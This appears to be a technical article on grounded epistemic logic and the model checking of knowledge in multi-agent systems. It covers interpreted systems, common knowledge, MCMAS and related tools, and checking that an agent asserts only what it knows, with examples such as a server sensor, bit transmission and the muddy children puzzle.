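# Grounded Epistemic Logic and Model Checking of Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems

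## Knowledge defined by an agent's local state

Epistemic logic has a notation and exact rules for statements about knowledge, such as "Alice knows that it is raining" and "Bob does not know whether Alice knows it". Philosophers developed it in the 1950s and 1960s, and in the 1980s computer scientists adopted it to reason about networks in which each machine has only part of the information. Grounded epistemic logic, which grew out of that work, starts from a concrete model of a system and defines an agent's knowledge by the agent's own state. The agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation the system could be in while the agent is in that same state. An agent can be a person, a robot, a program or a component as simple as a wire.

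Suppose a program monitors a server only through a sensor light. The light is meant to be green when the server is running and red when it is down, but a defect sometimes makes it stick on green when the server fails. There are three possible situations: the server is running and the light is green, the server is down and the light is red, or the server is down and the light is green.

| Situation | Server | Sensor | Light |
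|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | up | working | green |
| s2 | down | working | red |
| s3 | down | stuck | green |

When the light is red, only s2 is possible, so the program knows that the server is down. When the light is green, s1 and s3 are both possible. The server is up in one and down in the other, so the program does not know that the server is up, even when it is. This holds however rarely the sensor sticks, because a single possible counterexample is enough to rule out knowledge.

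### Possible worlds

Georg Henrik von Wright proposed a formal logic of knowledge in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) was the first book on the subject. The standard semantics (the rules that determine when a formula is true) uses possible worlds. An agent with incomplete information cannot tell which of several possible worlds is the actual one, and it knows whatever is true in all of them. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of someone who walks through San Francisco on a sunny day and has no information about London. San Francisco is sunny in every world this person considers possible, while London is sunny in some of those worlds and rainy in others. The walker therefore knows the weather in San Francisco but not in London. A reliable report of sunshine in London would add knowledge by ruling out the worlds in which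 it rains there.

Logicians make this precise with a Kripke structure. It consists of a set of worlds, a rule specifying which basic facts are true in each world, and for every agent a relation that links each world to the worlds the agent considers possible there. The formula K_i φ, "agent i knows φ", is true at a world if φ is true at every world agent i considers possible there. Since φ can itself contain a K, formulas can also express knowledge about knowledge. For example, K_1 K_2 p means that agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows p. "Agent i considers φ possible" is written ¬K_i ¬φ, where ¬ means "not".

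A card game shows how nested knowledge works. The deck has three cards, A, B and C. Two players take one card each and the third card stays face down, so there are six possible deals. Suppose player 1 holds A and player 2 holds B. Player 1 sees only card A, and so considers two deals possible, (A, B) and (A, C). Player 1 can rule out (B, C), but the structure must still contain it because in (A, C) player 2 holds C and considers (B, C) possible. If (B, C) were removed, player 2 would incorrectly be counted as knowing in (A, C) that player 1 holds A. Player 1 would then no longer know that player 2 doesn't know player 1 holds A.

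In the card game, the card in each player's hand determines that player's relation. The definition of a Kripke structure does not require any such basis, so the modeller can choose the relation freely. For example, the modeller could declare that the monitoring program, on seeing green, considers only s1 possible. "The program knows that the server is up" would then be true at s1, even though nothing in the program or the sensor supports it.

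### Agents, states and runs

An interpreted system closes this gap by first describing the states of the agents and their environment. At each moment, every agent has a local state containing all the information it has access to. A poker player's local state might include the player's cards, the bets so far and the information that another player likes to bluff. The environment includes everything else that is relevant, such as messages in transit or the terrain in front of a set of sensors. The global state consists of the environment's state and all the agents' local states.

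A run is one complete history of the system, a function that assigns a global state to each time 0, 1, 2 and so on. A point is a run together with a time. The clock is external, so an agent can tell the time only if its local state contains it. The run space is the set of all runs that the modeller counts as possible. An interpreted system is a run space together with a rule that determines which basic facts are true at each point.

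The framework generates histories from smaller parts, since there can be infinitely many of them, each infinitely long. Each agent has a set of possible actions and a protocol, which assigns to each local state the actions the agent may take there. Since a protocol depends only on the local state, an agent cannot act on information it does not have. The environment also has actions and a protocol, which can represent lost messages or failing hardware. At each step, everyone's actions combine into a joint action, and a transition function gives the next global state. The run space contains every history that starts in a permitted initial state and follows the protocols. Sometimes the modeller adds a condition on whole runs, such as "every message eventually arrives". No single step can violate that condition, because a message that has not arrived could still arrive later.

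In the server example, the environment's state records the condition of the server and the sensor, and the program's local state is the colour of the light. Suppose every run begins in s1 and no one repairs the server or the sensor. At each step the environment can change nothing, crash the server, or crash it and jam the sensor. The run space then contains the run that stays in s1 forever and the runs that switch at some time to s2 or s3 and stay there.

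### The clause for knowledge

Everything is now in place for the definition of knowledge:

> K_i φ is true at a point if and only if φ is true at every point of the run space where agent i has the same local state.

The matching points can lie in other runs and at other times. For example, a program that detects only the light's present colour cannot distinguish the first minute of green from the thousandth. The modeller decides how much of the past a local state retains, which affects both what the agent knows and how hard that knowledge is to check.

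The clause yields the principles that logicians call S5. Three of them follow because "has the same local state as" is an equivalence relation. The relation divides the points into cells, one for each local state the agent can be in. K_i φ is true at a point exactly when φ holds throughout that point's cell, so within a cell K_i φ is either true everywhere or false everywhere.

- What an agent knows is true (K_i φ ⇒ φ). The actual point belongs to its own cell, so if φ holds throughout the cell, it holds there.
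- An agent knows what it knows (K_i φ ⇒ K_i K_i φ). If K_i φ is true at one point of the cell, it is true at all of them, which is what K_i K_i φ requires.
- An agent knows what it does not know (¬K_i φ ⇒ K_i ¬K_i φ). If φ fails somewhere in the cell, that failure counts against K_i φ at every point of the cell, so ¬K_i φ holds at all of them.

In s3, for example, the program does not know that the server is down, and it knows that it does not know. The second claim means only that s1 and s3 share a cell and that the program lacks the knowledge in both states. It does not imply that the program examines itself.

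Two further properties hold in every Kripke structure, whatever its accessibility relation. If an agent knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, then it knows ψ. An agent also knows every formula that is true throughout the model. Together, these properties mean that every agent knows all the logical consequences of what it knows. This is called logical omniscience.

Philosophers have argued for decades over which of these principles hold for human knowledge. Fagin and colleagues think that no single model of knowledge is right and that different applications call for different models. There is little to dispute about knowledge as the clause defines it, since the principles follow from that definition.

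A slightly richer case is the bit-transmission problem, which Fagin and colleagues use as a running example. A sender must get one bit to a receiver over a line that can drop any message in either direction. The sender transmits the bit in every round until it receives an acknowledgement. The receiver, once it has the bit, sends acknowledgements forever. The sender's local state is its bit, plus a mark once an acknowledgement has arrived. The receiver's local state is either empty or the bit it received. Under the clause, a receiver in state 1 knows that the bit is 1, because the sender's bit is 1 at every point where the receiver is in that state. Once the sender has its mark, it knows that the receiver knows the bit. The receiver never knows that an acknowledgement got through. Even if it recorded when messages arrived, silence from the sender could always mean that the line had dropped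 the sender's messages.

### Adding time

Many statements of interest concern what an agent will know later. Temporal operators express them, and each looks along the current run from the current moment:

- *always* φ: φ is true now and at every later time;
- *eventually* φ: φ is true now or at some later time;
- φ *until* ψ: ψ is true now or at some later time, and φ is true at every moment before that.

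"The receiver eventually knows the bit" is written as *eventually* (K_R(bit = 0) or K_R(bit = 1)), where R is the receiver. This formula is false in the run in which the line drops every message. It is true in every run if the modeller assumes that a message sent over and over eventually arrives.

These operators follow a single run. Model checkers often use a branching version, which covers all the ways the system could continue from the current global state. Lomuscio and Penczek (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, write AG φ for "on every continuation, φ is always true" and EF φ for "on some continuation, φ is eventually true".

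Some useful specifications combine time and knowledge. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, calls a system diagnosable if, whenever an error occurs, the observer eventually knows that it occurred. One system in these lecture notes is diagnosable because a new, visible signal always appears some time after an error. Another is not, because it looks the same to the observer whether or not the error occurs. The server example is not diagnosable for the same reason, since the light stays green forever in a run that switches to s3, just as it does in the run where the server never crashes. A log of every past reading would not help, because every reading would be green.

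### Common knowledge

With several agents, it can matter whether everyone knows that everyone knows a fact. For example, a driver who knows that red means stop is safe at a crossing only if the other drivers also know it and know that everyone does. A fact φ is common knowledge in a group G, written C_G φ, if everyone in G knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis introduced the notion in 1969 in a study of conventions.

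The server example can be extended with a technician who can see whether the server is running but cannot see the light. In s2 the program and the technician both know that the server is down. But the technician does not know that the program knows this, because the technician cannot tell s2 from s3, where the program sees green and so does not know that the server is down. The fact is therefore not common knowledge in s2, although both of them know it.

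C_G φ is true at a point exactly if φ is true at every point reachable from it by a chain of steps, where each step keeps the local state of some member of G the same. The technician's local state is the same at s2 and s3, and the program's is the same at s3 and s1, so a chain leads from s2 to s1, where the server is up.

Public announcements can turn facts that everyone already knows into common knowledge. In a well-known puzzle, two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads, and each sees only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew. But Alice had thought her own forehead might be clean, and in that case Bob would have seen no mud and would not have known that anyone was muddy. After the announcement, she knows that Bob knows. When Bob then says that he cannot tell whether he is muddy, Alice concludes that she is muddy,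 because if she were clean, he would have known that the mud was on him.

Private messages over an imperfect channel are much less effective at creating common knowledge. In the bit-transmission problem, the sender could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but would not know whether that message had arrived, and the same problem would recur in every further round. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, were the first to show that in many systems agents cannot gain common knowledge at all, yet agreement and coordinated action require it. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1998), in *Common knowledge revisited*, discuss two ways out of this paradox. One is to describe time more coarsely, so that nearly simultaneous events count as simultaneous, and the other is to settle for a looser form of coordination.

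### What grounding adds

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist who works on multi-agent systems, named the general requirement in *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency* (2000), which calls a theory of agency computationally grounded if it has an interpretation in terms of some concrete computational model. Wooldridge argues that without such an interpretation, nobody can claim that the theory expresses properties of real multi-agent systems. An interpreted system meets this requirement because equality of local states determines the relation, whereas a Kripke structure with a hand-drawn relation does not unless someone explains where the relation comes from. An interpreted system also gives rise to an ordinary Kripke structure whose worlds are the points, so the existing theory of epistemic logic still applies. Software can compare local states mechanically. *MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu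 and Raimondi, 2015) defines knowledge for the verification program of that name by applying the clause above to the global states the system can reach.

The framework is older than Wooldridge's term for it. According to Lomuscio and Penczek, three groups arrived at it independently: Halpern and Moses, whose paper first appeared at a conference in 1984; Rohit Parikh and Ramaswamy Ramanujam; and Stanley Rosenschein, whose version is called situated automata. The 1995 textbook then made it popular.

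Grounding also constrains which states of knowledge can arise. In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) asked whether every Kripke structure that obeys S5 describes a situation some real system could be in, and found that it depends on the system. Suppose Alice and Bob are robots that observe the weather and then exchange messages. They never forget anything, their messages are always honest, and the weather does not interfere with communication. Let p be "it is raining in San Francisco". Suppose Alice does not know whether p is true, but has narrowed the situation down to two alternatives. In the first, p is true and Bob knows this. In the second, p is false, but Bob does not know this. This state of knowledge is consistent with S5, but these robots can never be in it.

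Suppose p were false. Then neither robot would know that p was false. Bob could truthfully send the message "I don't know p", and Alice would rule out the first alternative and conclude that p is false. But two agents cannot find out about the weather just by talking to each other if neither knew anything about it beforehand. So p must be true. The same argument works at every point where Alice has the same local state, so p is true at all of them. By the definition, Alice knows p, which contradicts the assumption that she does not.

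Now let p be "the line between Alice and Bob is up". Alice sends "Hello", and it arrives. Bob now knows that the line is up, but Alice does not, since she cannot tell whether her message got through. She does know that if the line were down, Bob could not tell whether it was down or she had sent nothing. This state of knowledge was impossible in the previous case. The proof fails here because Bob could not send his message over a dead line. Both cases use the same S5 axioms and differ only in their runs.

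The definition still depends on the modeller, who chooses what goes into the local states and which runs count as possible. Those choices determine what the agents know. If the server example omits s3, the program knows, on seeing green, that the server is up. If s3 stays but the program's local state also includes the result of a sensor self-test, the program can tell s1 from s3. The principle that what an agent knows is true therefore holds for the real system only if the run space contains everything the real system can do. If real sensors stick and the model omits this, the program will know things in the model that it does not know in reality. Fagin and colleagues call describing a system well "far more of an art than a science". A grounded semantics does make the assumptions explicit enough for an engineer to dispute them, for example by checking whether the sensor hardware can stick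 on green.

### Knowledge ascribed from outside

Under this definition, a person who analyses the system ascribes knowledge to the agent from outside. The agent does not have to compute what it knows, represent it or answer questions about it, so even a monitoring program or a wire can know something. If the program in the server example were a single line of code that sounds an alarm at red, it would know that the server is down in the same sense as a program that reasoned about sensors and their faults, provided that both had the same local states and the same run space.

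Fagin and colleagues explained in a 1986 paper that artificial intelligence already had an alternative to the classical way of ascribing knowledge to machines. The classical approach ascribes knowledge based on what a machine has stored in its data structures, such as a list of logical formulas. Rosenschein's situated automata approach uses the information that the machine's state carries, whether or not the machine holds it in readable form. For example, a red light carries the information that the server is down because of how the sensor works and which faults it can have, even if the program contains no sentence to that effect.

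The main argument for the external notion is that engineers already use it. When someone analysing a network protocol says that process 2 does not yet know that process 3 is faulty, they often mean just what the clause states, that process 2 could be in the same state with process 3 working properly, or at least that nothing in process 2's state rules that out. The notion suits designers well because they want to find out whether a component has enough information to do its job.

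This definition works less well when the agent has to act on its knowledge. A slow child in the mud puzzle may have all the information needed to work out the answer and still fail to answer. The child knows the answer under this definition, but would also have to do the reasoning to say "yes" at the right moment. The clause for K_i does not account for reasoning or how long it takes.

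## How a model checker computes what an agent knows

A program with a model of the whole system can work out what an agent knows, even if the agent cannot. Such a program, called a model checker, takes a description of a system and a formula, and decides whether the formula is true of that system. MCMAS, an open-source model checker for multi-agent systems, first appeared in 2003. It computes every global state the system can reach, then finds the reachable states in which the formula is true. If these include all the initial states, MCMAS returns "true".

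### Describing the system

The input is a program in ISPL, the Interpreted Systems Programming Language, which follows the definition of an interpreted system closely. Each agent has variables, whose values make up its local state, and a list of actions. A protocol section specifies which actions the agent may take in which local states, and an evolution section specifies how everyone's actions change its variables. The environment has the same four parts. In the server example it could look like this:

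```
Agent Environment
  Vars:
    server : {up, down};
    sensor : {working, stuck};
    light  : {green, red};
  end Vars
  Actions = {nothing, crash, crash_and_jam};
  Protocol:
    server=up   : {nothing, crash, crash_and_jam};
    server=down : {nothing};
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
    (server=down and light=red) if Action=crash;
    (server=down and sensor=stuck) if Action=crash_and_jam;
  end Evolution
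end Agent
```

Other agents can see these variables only if the modeller grants them access. Here the modeller gives the monitoring program access to `light` and the technician access to `server`. The rest of the file defines the basic facts, such as "up" and "down", and lists the initial states and the formulas to check. The only initial state in this example is s1, in which the server is up, the sensor is working and the light is green.

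### Finding the reachable states

Three variables with two values each allow eight combinations, but most never occur. MCMAS starts with the initial states, adds every state reachable in one step, and repeats until it finds no new ones. In the server example, the first round adds s2 and s3 to s1, and the second adds nothing.

The tool must exclude the five other combinations when it evaluates knowledge. In one of them, the server is up and the sensor is working, but the light is red. If the tool counted that combination as possible, the program would not know that the server is down when it sees a red light. Huang and van der Meyden, in *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, add a restriction for models with a fairness condition, which requires something to happen infinitely often in every run. In those models, the tool must also exclude reachable states from which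 no run satisfies the condition.

### Labelling the states

MCMAS works through a formula from the inside out and computes, for each part, the set of reachable states where that part is true. For a basic fact it looks up the set. "Not" gives the complement and "or" gives the union. For K_i φ it does the following:

1. Take the reachable states where φ is false.
2. Add every reachable state in which agent i has the same local state as in one of them.
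3. Return the remaining reachable states.

This follows from the clause for knowledge, because an agent fails to know φ exactly when φ is false somewhere in its current cell. The clause ranges over infinitely many points, but the tool needs only the finite set of reachable global states. This is because two points with the same global state also have the same local states, and the branching-time formulas that MCMAS accepts have the same truth value at both.

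The table applies the procedure to the server example, where P is the program and T the technician.

| Formula | Inner formula false in | After step 2 | True in |
|---|---|---|---|
| K_P up | s2, s3 | s1, s2, s3 | no state |
| K_P down | s1 | s1, s3 | s2 |
| K_T K_P down | s1, s3 | s1, s2, s3 | no state |

In the first row, the checker adds s1 to s3 because the light is green in both, so the program never knows that the server is up. In the second row, the checker adds s3 to s1 for the same reason, and only s2 remains. The third row starts from the result of the second. The technician cannot tell s2 from s3, so never knows that the program knows.

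The model checker evaluates temporal operators using the same sets. For example, AG(down ⇒ K_P down) means that whenever the server is down, the program knows it. The part in brackets is true in s1, where the server is up, and in s2, but false in s3. To evaluate AG, the checker removes every state from which the system can reach s3. These include the initial state, s1, so the result is "false".

For common knowledge, the tool repeats step 2 for all members of the group until the set stops growing. To find where it is common knowledge between P and T that the server is down, the tool starts with s1, where the server is up. It adds s3 because P sees a green light in both s1 and s3, then adds s2 because T sees the server down in both s2 and s3. The set now contains every state, so the fact is not common knowledge in any of them.

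### Decision diagrams

Listing states soon becomes impossible, because each added yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. MCMAS therefore represents a set of states as a Boolean function that takes the variables' values and returns "true" for the states in the set. The server example uses three variables: d (the server is down), j (the sensor is stuck) and g (the light is green). The function for the reachable states returns "true" for s1 (d=0, j=0, g=1), s2 (d=1, j=0, g=0) and s3 (d=1, j=1, g=1).

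A binary decision diagram stores such a function as a graph. The full decision tree tests d, then j, then g, with seven tests and eight leaves marked "true" or "false". The diagram merges identical parts of this tree and removes any test whose outcomes both lead to the same result. If the server is up and the sensor is stuck, the answer is "false" whatever the colour of the light, so the test of g on that branch is unnecessary. The tests of g that lead to s1 and s3 are identical and merge into one. This leaves five tests and two leaves. In larger models, the diagram can be smaller than the full tree by many orders of magnitude.

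Lomuscio and Penczek explain in *Symbolic model checking for temporal-epistemic logic*, an updated version of their 2007 survey, that every Boolean function has exactly one fully reduced diagram once the order of the variables is fixed. A program can therefore tell whether two sets are equal by comparing the roots of their diagrams, so it can quickly detect when a round of the search has added nothing. The time needed for other operations depends on the size of the diagrams and not directly on the number of states. According to Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026) in *iSMC*, computing a complement takes time proportional to the diagram's size, and computing an intersection or union takes time at most proportional to the product of the two diagrams' sizes.

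MCMAS carries out step 2 of the procedure for K_i φ without comparing pairs of states, which could take a lot of computation. It drops from the diagram all variables that are not part of agent i's local state, then intersects the result with the reachable states. For K_P down, step 2 starts from the set containing only s1, whose function is "not d, not j, and g". Dropping d and j leaves "g", which represents the set of all states with a green light. The reachable states in that set are s1 and s3, as in the table.

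Diagrams can grow large if they test the variables in a bad order. In *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking*, Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues (2025) give the example of a formula with 2n variables that is true if p_1 and p_{n+1} are both true, or p_2 and p_{n+2}, and so on. A diagram that tests the variables in numerical order needs at least 2^(n+1) nodes, or about two million for n = 20, because its nodes must distinguish every combination of values of the first n variables before it tests the rest. If the order puts the two variables of each pair next to each other, the size grows only in proportion to n. MCMAS offers four ways of grouping the variables and can reorder them during the computation.

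### The bit-transmission protocol

In the bit-transmission problem from the previous section, a sender transmits a bit over an unreliable line until it gets an acknowledgement. Lomuscio and colleagues use it to introduce ISPL. The sender has two variables, its bit and whether an acknowledgement has arrived, and the receiver has one, which is empty, 0 or 1. At each step the environment delivers messages in both directions, in one direction or not at all. Neither agent sees the environment's choice, so six combinations of their local states are all that matter for their knowledge:

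| State | Sender's bit | Acknowledged | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 0 | no | empty |
| b0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| c0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| a1 | 1 | no | empty |
| b1 | 1 | no | 1 |
| c1 | 1 | yes | 1 |

One formula in the ISPL file is true if, whenever the bit is 0 and the sender has an acknowledgement, the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit is 0. The model checker starts with the receiver. "The bit is 0" is false in a1, b1 and c1. The receiver is empty in both a1 and a0, so step 2 adds a0, and the receiver knows the bit is 0 in the remaining states, b0 and c0. The model checker then repeats the steps for the sender, starting from a0, a1, b1 and c1, where the receiver lacks this knowledge. The sender's local state is the same in a0 and b0, so step 2 adds b0 and only c0 remains. Since c0 is the only state where the bit is 0 and the sender has an acknowledgement, the formula is true.

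Another formula in the file expresses the stronger claim that in c0 it is common knowledge that the bit is 0. The search again starts from a1, b1 and c1. It adds a0 because a receiver that holds nothing cannot tell a0 from a1, then b0 because a sender without an acknowledgement cannot tell b0 from a0, and then c0 because a receiver that holds a 0 cannot tell c0 from b0. The set then contains all six states, so it is never common knowledge that the bit is 0, and MCMAS returns "false".

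This happens even though the file includes a fairness condition under which the line works in both directions infinitely often. An acknowledgement will therefore arrive eventually, but the receiver can never be sure that it has already arrived. If communication is not guaranteed at all, Halpern and Moses proved that nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have done so without communication. They applied this to two generals who must attack together and can communicate only through messengers who may not get through. Any correct protocol would make the attack common knowledge at the moment it happens, so if the generals never attack without having communicated, they can never attack.

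### Counterexamples to knowledge

When an ordinary temporal claim is false, a model checker can usually show a run that leads to the error. To refute a claim that an agent knows φ, it must also show a second reachable state where the agent has the same local state and φ is false. Suppose someone claims that whenever the light is green, the program knows that the server is up. This fails in s1 because the program has the same local state in s3, where the server is down. The counterexample consists of s3 and the run that reaches it, in which the server crashes and the sensor jams. An engineer who sees it can fix the sensor, give the program more information, or decide that the model is wrong because real sensors cannot jam.

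Claims about time and knowledge together need larger counterexamples. Busard and Pecheur (2012), in *Rich Counter-Examples for Temporal-Epistemic Logic Model Checking*, describe a game in which Alice picks a number between 10 and 100 and Bob must find out whether it is prime. He may ask three times whether some number divides it. The claim that Bob always eventually knows the answer is false. If Alice picks 19 and Bob asks about 2, 3 and 5, he gets three negative answers but still cannot rule out 49, which is not prime. To explain the failure, a counterexample must show, for every moment of the game, a prime and a non-prime that are both still possible, and a run that leads to each. A list of Bob's questions and Alice's answers does not show this. The result is a tree, and Busard and Pecheur label each branch with the part of the formula it explains. They note that such trees can become too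 large to read when operators are deeply nested. MCMAS also returns counterexamples as trees.

### How large a model can be

Lomuscio and colleagues measured how MCMAS performs as the number of children in the muddy children puzzle grows. They used a 2.3 GHz AMD processor with 8 GB of memory and tried all four variable orders.

| Children | Boolean variables | Default order (seconds) | Fastest order (seconds) |
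|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 111 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 213 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 60 | 313 | 39.6 | 39.6 |
| 80 | 415 | 144 | 144 |
| 100 | 515 | 432 | 385 |
| 120 | 615 | 1,037 | 784 |

With 120 children there are about 10^36 possible patterns of mud, too many to examine one at a time. The running times are short because the children are all alike and the puzzle is regular, which keeps the diagrams small.

The number of variables is a poor guide to the running time, since other puzzles of similar size take much longer to check. In one, a warden sends a randomly chosen prisoner each day to a room with a light that the prisoner may switch on or off, and all go free once one of them correctly announces that everybody has been there. With 25 prisoners the model has 196 variables, slightly fewer than the model with 40 children. MCMAS took 8,682 seconds to check it in the default order, compared with less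 than seven seconds for the children.

Lomuscio and colleagues report that MCMAS handled models of web services and business processes with up to 10^12 states without difficulty. A program that examined a million states per second would need more than eleven days to visit each one once. Lomuscio and Penczek put the practical limit between 10^6 and 10^26 reachable states, depending on the example.

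### Other tools

Several other programs check knowledge or related properties. They differ in how they search, and in what they allow the local state to contain.

| Tool | Search method | Local state | Special features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCMAS | decision diagrams | current values only | strategies; counterexamples for knowledge |
| MCK | decision diagrams, bounded or explicit search | current observation, optionally with a clock or memory | derives programs from knowledge conditions |
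| MCTK | decision diagrams | current observation only | input in the style of the NuSMV model checker |
| Verics | SAT solving | current values only | real-time systems |
| SMCDEL | decision diagrams | observed variables | announcements and other events |
| VITAMIN | interchangeable modules | depends on the model | many logics in one framework |

MCK, from the University of New South Wales, gives the modeller the most choice about memory. For the same system, the modeller can base an agent's knowledge on its current observation alone, on that observation and a clock, or on perfect recall in one of two forms. MCK can also derive a protocol from a rule about knowledge, as *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) shows. The modeller writes a rule such as "decide once you know that it is safe", and MCK computes the local states in which the agent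 has that knowledge. In MCMAS, an ISPL protocol can refer only to local states, so the modeller would have to work out the right ones first. Lomuscio and colleagues found MCMAS faster than both MCK and MCTK on a protocol for anonymous announcements, with all three tools using current observations only.

Verics searches for a counterexample of at most k steps, starting with k = 1, so it does not need to compute all the reachable states. To refute the claim that the program always knows when the server is down, it needs two runs from the initial state. One must reach a state where the server is down, and the other a state where the server is up and the light has the same colour. Verics turns these requirements into one propositional formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. Here k = 1 is enough, since one run can step from s1 to s3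 and the other has a green light from the start. If the solver finds none, Verics increases k.

The method can find errors that occur early in models too large for a full search, and Lomuscio and Penczek report examples with fragments of models with 10^100 or more states. But finding no counterexample within k steps proves the claim only if k has reached the full depth of the model. Verics also has an unbounded mode for such proofs. In comparisons, Verics did better on some systems and MCMAS on others.

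SMCDEL uses dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how events such as announcements change what agents know. Gattinger's *SMCDEL* gives the example of three muddy children, where the input has one variable for each forehead and a list of the foreheads each child can see. When queried for the situations in which Alice knows whether she is muddy after the father announces that at least one child is, the tool returns the one where only Alice is muddy and the one where nobody is. The second is included only because the father could not truthfully make the announcement there, which makes any claim about what follows it trivially true. The tool also confirms that after two rounds in which no child knows the answer, it is common knowledge that all three are muddy.

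Behnke and colleagues compared the decision diagrams in SMCDEL with mental programs, which are short instructions for turning one situation into another that the agent considers possible. For an agent that sees only p, the mental program is "set every variable except p to any value". Some short mental programs can be expressed only by exponentially large diagrams, and Behnke and colleagues conjecture that the reverse also happens. They also give a checking algorithm that needs little memory but can take exponential time, whereas SMCDEL's method can run out of memory on a short formula. Decision diagrams outperform explicit lists of worlds in benchmarks, but Behnke and colleagues had not yet benchmarked mental programs.

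In *VITAMIN*, Ferrando and Malvone (2024) argue that MCMAS is hard to extend and poorly documented for outside developers. To address this, their tool, also called VITAMIN, keeps logics, models and checking algorithms in separate modules and guides beginners through a web page. Its design covers temporal and strategic logics, so it is not a direct replacement for MCMAS when checking knowledge. *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (2025) reports that the tool supports twelve logics and still describes it as a prototype.

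Researchers are using and extending VITAMIN in 2026. For example, *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check strategies proposed by a language model. Version 1.3.0 of SMCDEL dates from April 2024, according to its Hackage page, and Behnke and colleagues plan to add their newer code to it. The University of New South Wales offers MCK as a web application, with examples on consensus protocols. MCMAS is ageing but still in use. Its latest public release from Imperial College London, 1.3.0, has a graphical interface that requires Java 7, released in 2011. Even so, *Efficient Model Checking for the Alternating-Time μ-Calculus via Effectivity Frames* (2025) uses that release as the state of the art for one logic of strategies. Luo describes MCTK2, the successor to MCTK, as under development.

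### What a verdict of "true" depends on

A model checker can contain errors. Czerner and colleagues built iSMC, a model checker for temporal formulas whose answers can be checked by a separate, much simpler program. This program uses random queries about the computation, and a wrong answer is very unlikely to pass. In their experiments, the chance of accepting a wrong answer was at most about one in four million, and the check took at most 3.6 seconds. However, solving took on average almost six times as long as with NuSMV. iSMC does not handle knowledge, but the procedure for K_i φ uses only operations on decision diagrams that iSMC can already certify, so an extension looks feasible.

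The model must also be finite. A modeller has to divide a quantity such as temperature into a limited number of ranges, and this can distort knowledge in either direction. If the agent's own readings are too coarse, it will know less in the model than in reality. If the environment is too coarse, the one state that would have refuted a claim may be missing, so the agent may seem to know more than it does. Even whole numbers need an upper limit in ISPL. When a counter exceeds its limit, MCMAS replaces the value with one inside the permitted range, so the model can behave in unintended ways. MCMAS checks for such overflows only if the user turns that option on. The number of agents is also fixed, so a result for 120 children does not establish the same result for 121, although Imperial College London's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* offers experimental versions of MCMAS for systems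 with any number of agents.

Most importantly, the model must include everything relevant that the real system can do. If the modeller leaves out s3, MCMAS will report that the program knows, on seeing green, that the server is up. A fairness condition can cause the same mistake less visibly. Suppose the modeller requires the sensor to work infinitely often, intending only to exclude unrealistic runs. Nobody repairs the sensor in this model, so every run that reaches s3 violates the condition. MCMAS then excludes s3, and a green light again seems to guarantee that the server is up.

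Generating the model automatically reduces the risk of copying errors. Lomuscio and colleagues describe a compiler that translates WS-BPEL, an industrial language for combining web services, into ISPL. They used it on a software procurement process with about a million reachable states. MCMAS confirmed within seconds that as long as the client keeps to the contract, it knows that either the system is correctly installed or somebody will pay a penalty. But a compiler can translate only what the source code contains, so someone still has to add by hand any possible server failure that the code leaves out.

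## Checking that an agent asserts only what it knows

A model checker can test whether an agent ever claims more than its information supports. Let say_i(p) mean that agent i is now asserting p. The requirement that i asserts p only if it knows p is then

> AG(say_i(p) ⇒ K_i p)

Lomuscio and colleagues use MCMAS to check a formula of this kind for the muddy children puzzle. An adult repeatedly asks whether any child knows if he or she is muddy, and the formula for child i is

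> AG((muddy_i and saysknows_i) ⇒ K_i muddy_i)

The fact saysknows_i is true once child i has claimed to know whether it is muddy. The child does not say which answer it has in mind, so the formula adds muddy_i as a condition. The formula is true if every muddy child who claims to know does know that it is muddy.

Basic facts in ISPL describe states, not actions, so the model has to store the child's claim in a variable. This works because who is muddy doesn't change. If the asserted fact p could change, the modeller would have to compare the stored claim with the value p had when the agent made the assertion.

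### Never being wrong amounts to knowing

Suppose that i's local state determines whether i is asserting p. In other words, at any two points where i has the same local state, it asserts p at both or at neither. Then two conditions are equivalent:

- Accuracy: say_i(p) ⇒ p is true at every point.
- Knowledge: say_i(p) ⇒ K_i p is true at every point.

The knowledge condition implies accuracy. If the condition holds and an agent i asserts p at some point, then i knows p at that point, and whatever an agent knows is true.

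Accuracy implies knowledge. If agent i asserts p at some point, it also asserts p at every point where it has the same local state, because its local state determines what it asserts. By the accuracy condition, p is true at all of these points, which is what K_i p means.

A modeller can therefore check AG(say_i(p) ⇒ p) with an ordinary temporal model checker. This check removes only the outer knowledge operator, so if a sender asserts "the receiver knows the bit", the checker still has to compute what the receiver knows.

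The same argument works for actions other than assertions. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) calls the general result the knowledge of preconditions principle. If a fact is a necessary condition for an agent's action, then the agent's knowing that fact is also a necessary condition for the action. The principle applies to actions that the agent's local state determines, which Moses calls conscious actions. For example, suppose a bank's cash machines may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Although this rule does not mention knowledge, a machine that has lost its connection to the bank must turn away even a rich customer, because its local state would be the same if the account were empty.

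In another of Moses's examples, four agents in a line each hold a number, and agent 1 must print the largest number and nothing else. Agent 1 holds 75 and learns that agent 2 holds 100. It cannot print 100 if agent 3 might hold 150. But if the agents follow a protocol in which each one, starting at the far end, passes on the larger of its own number and the number it has received, a single message of 100 from agent 2 is enough for agent 1 to print 100.

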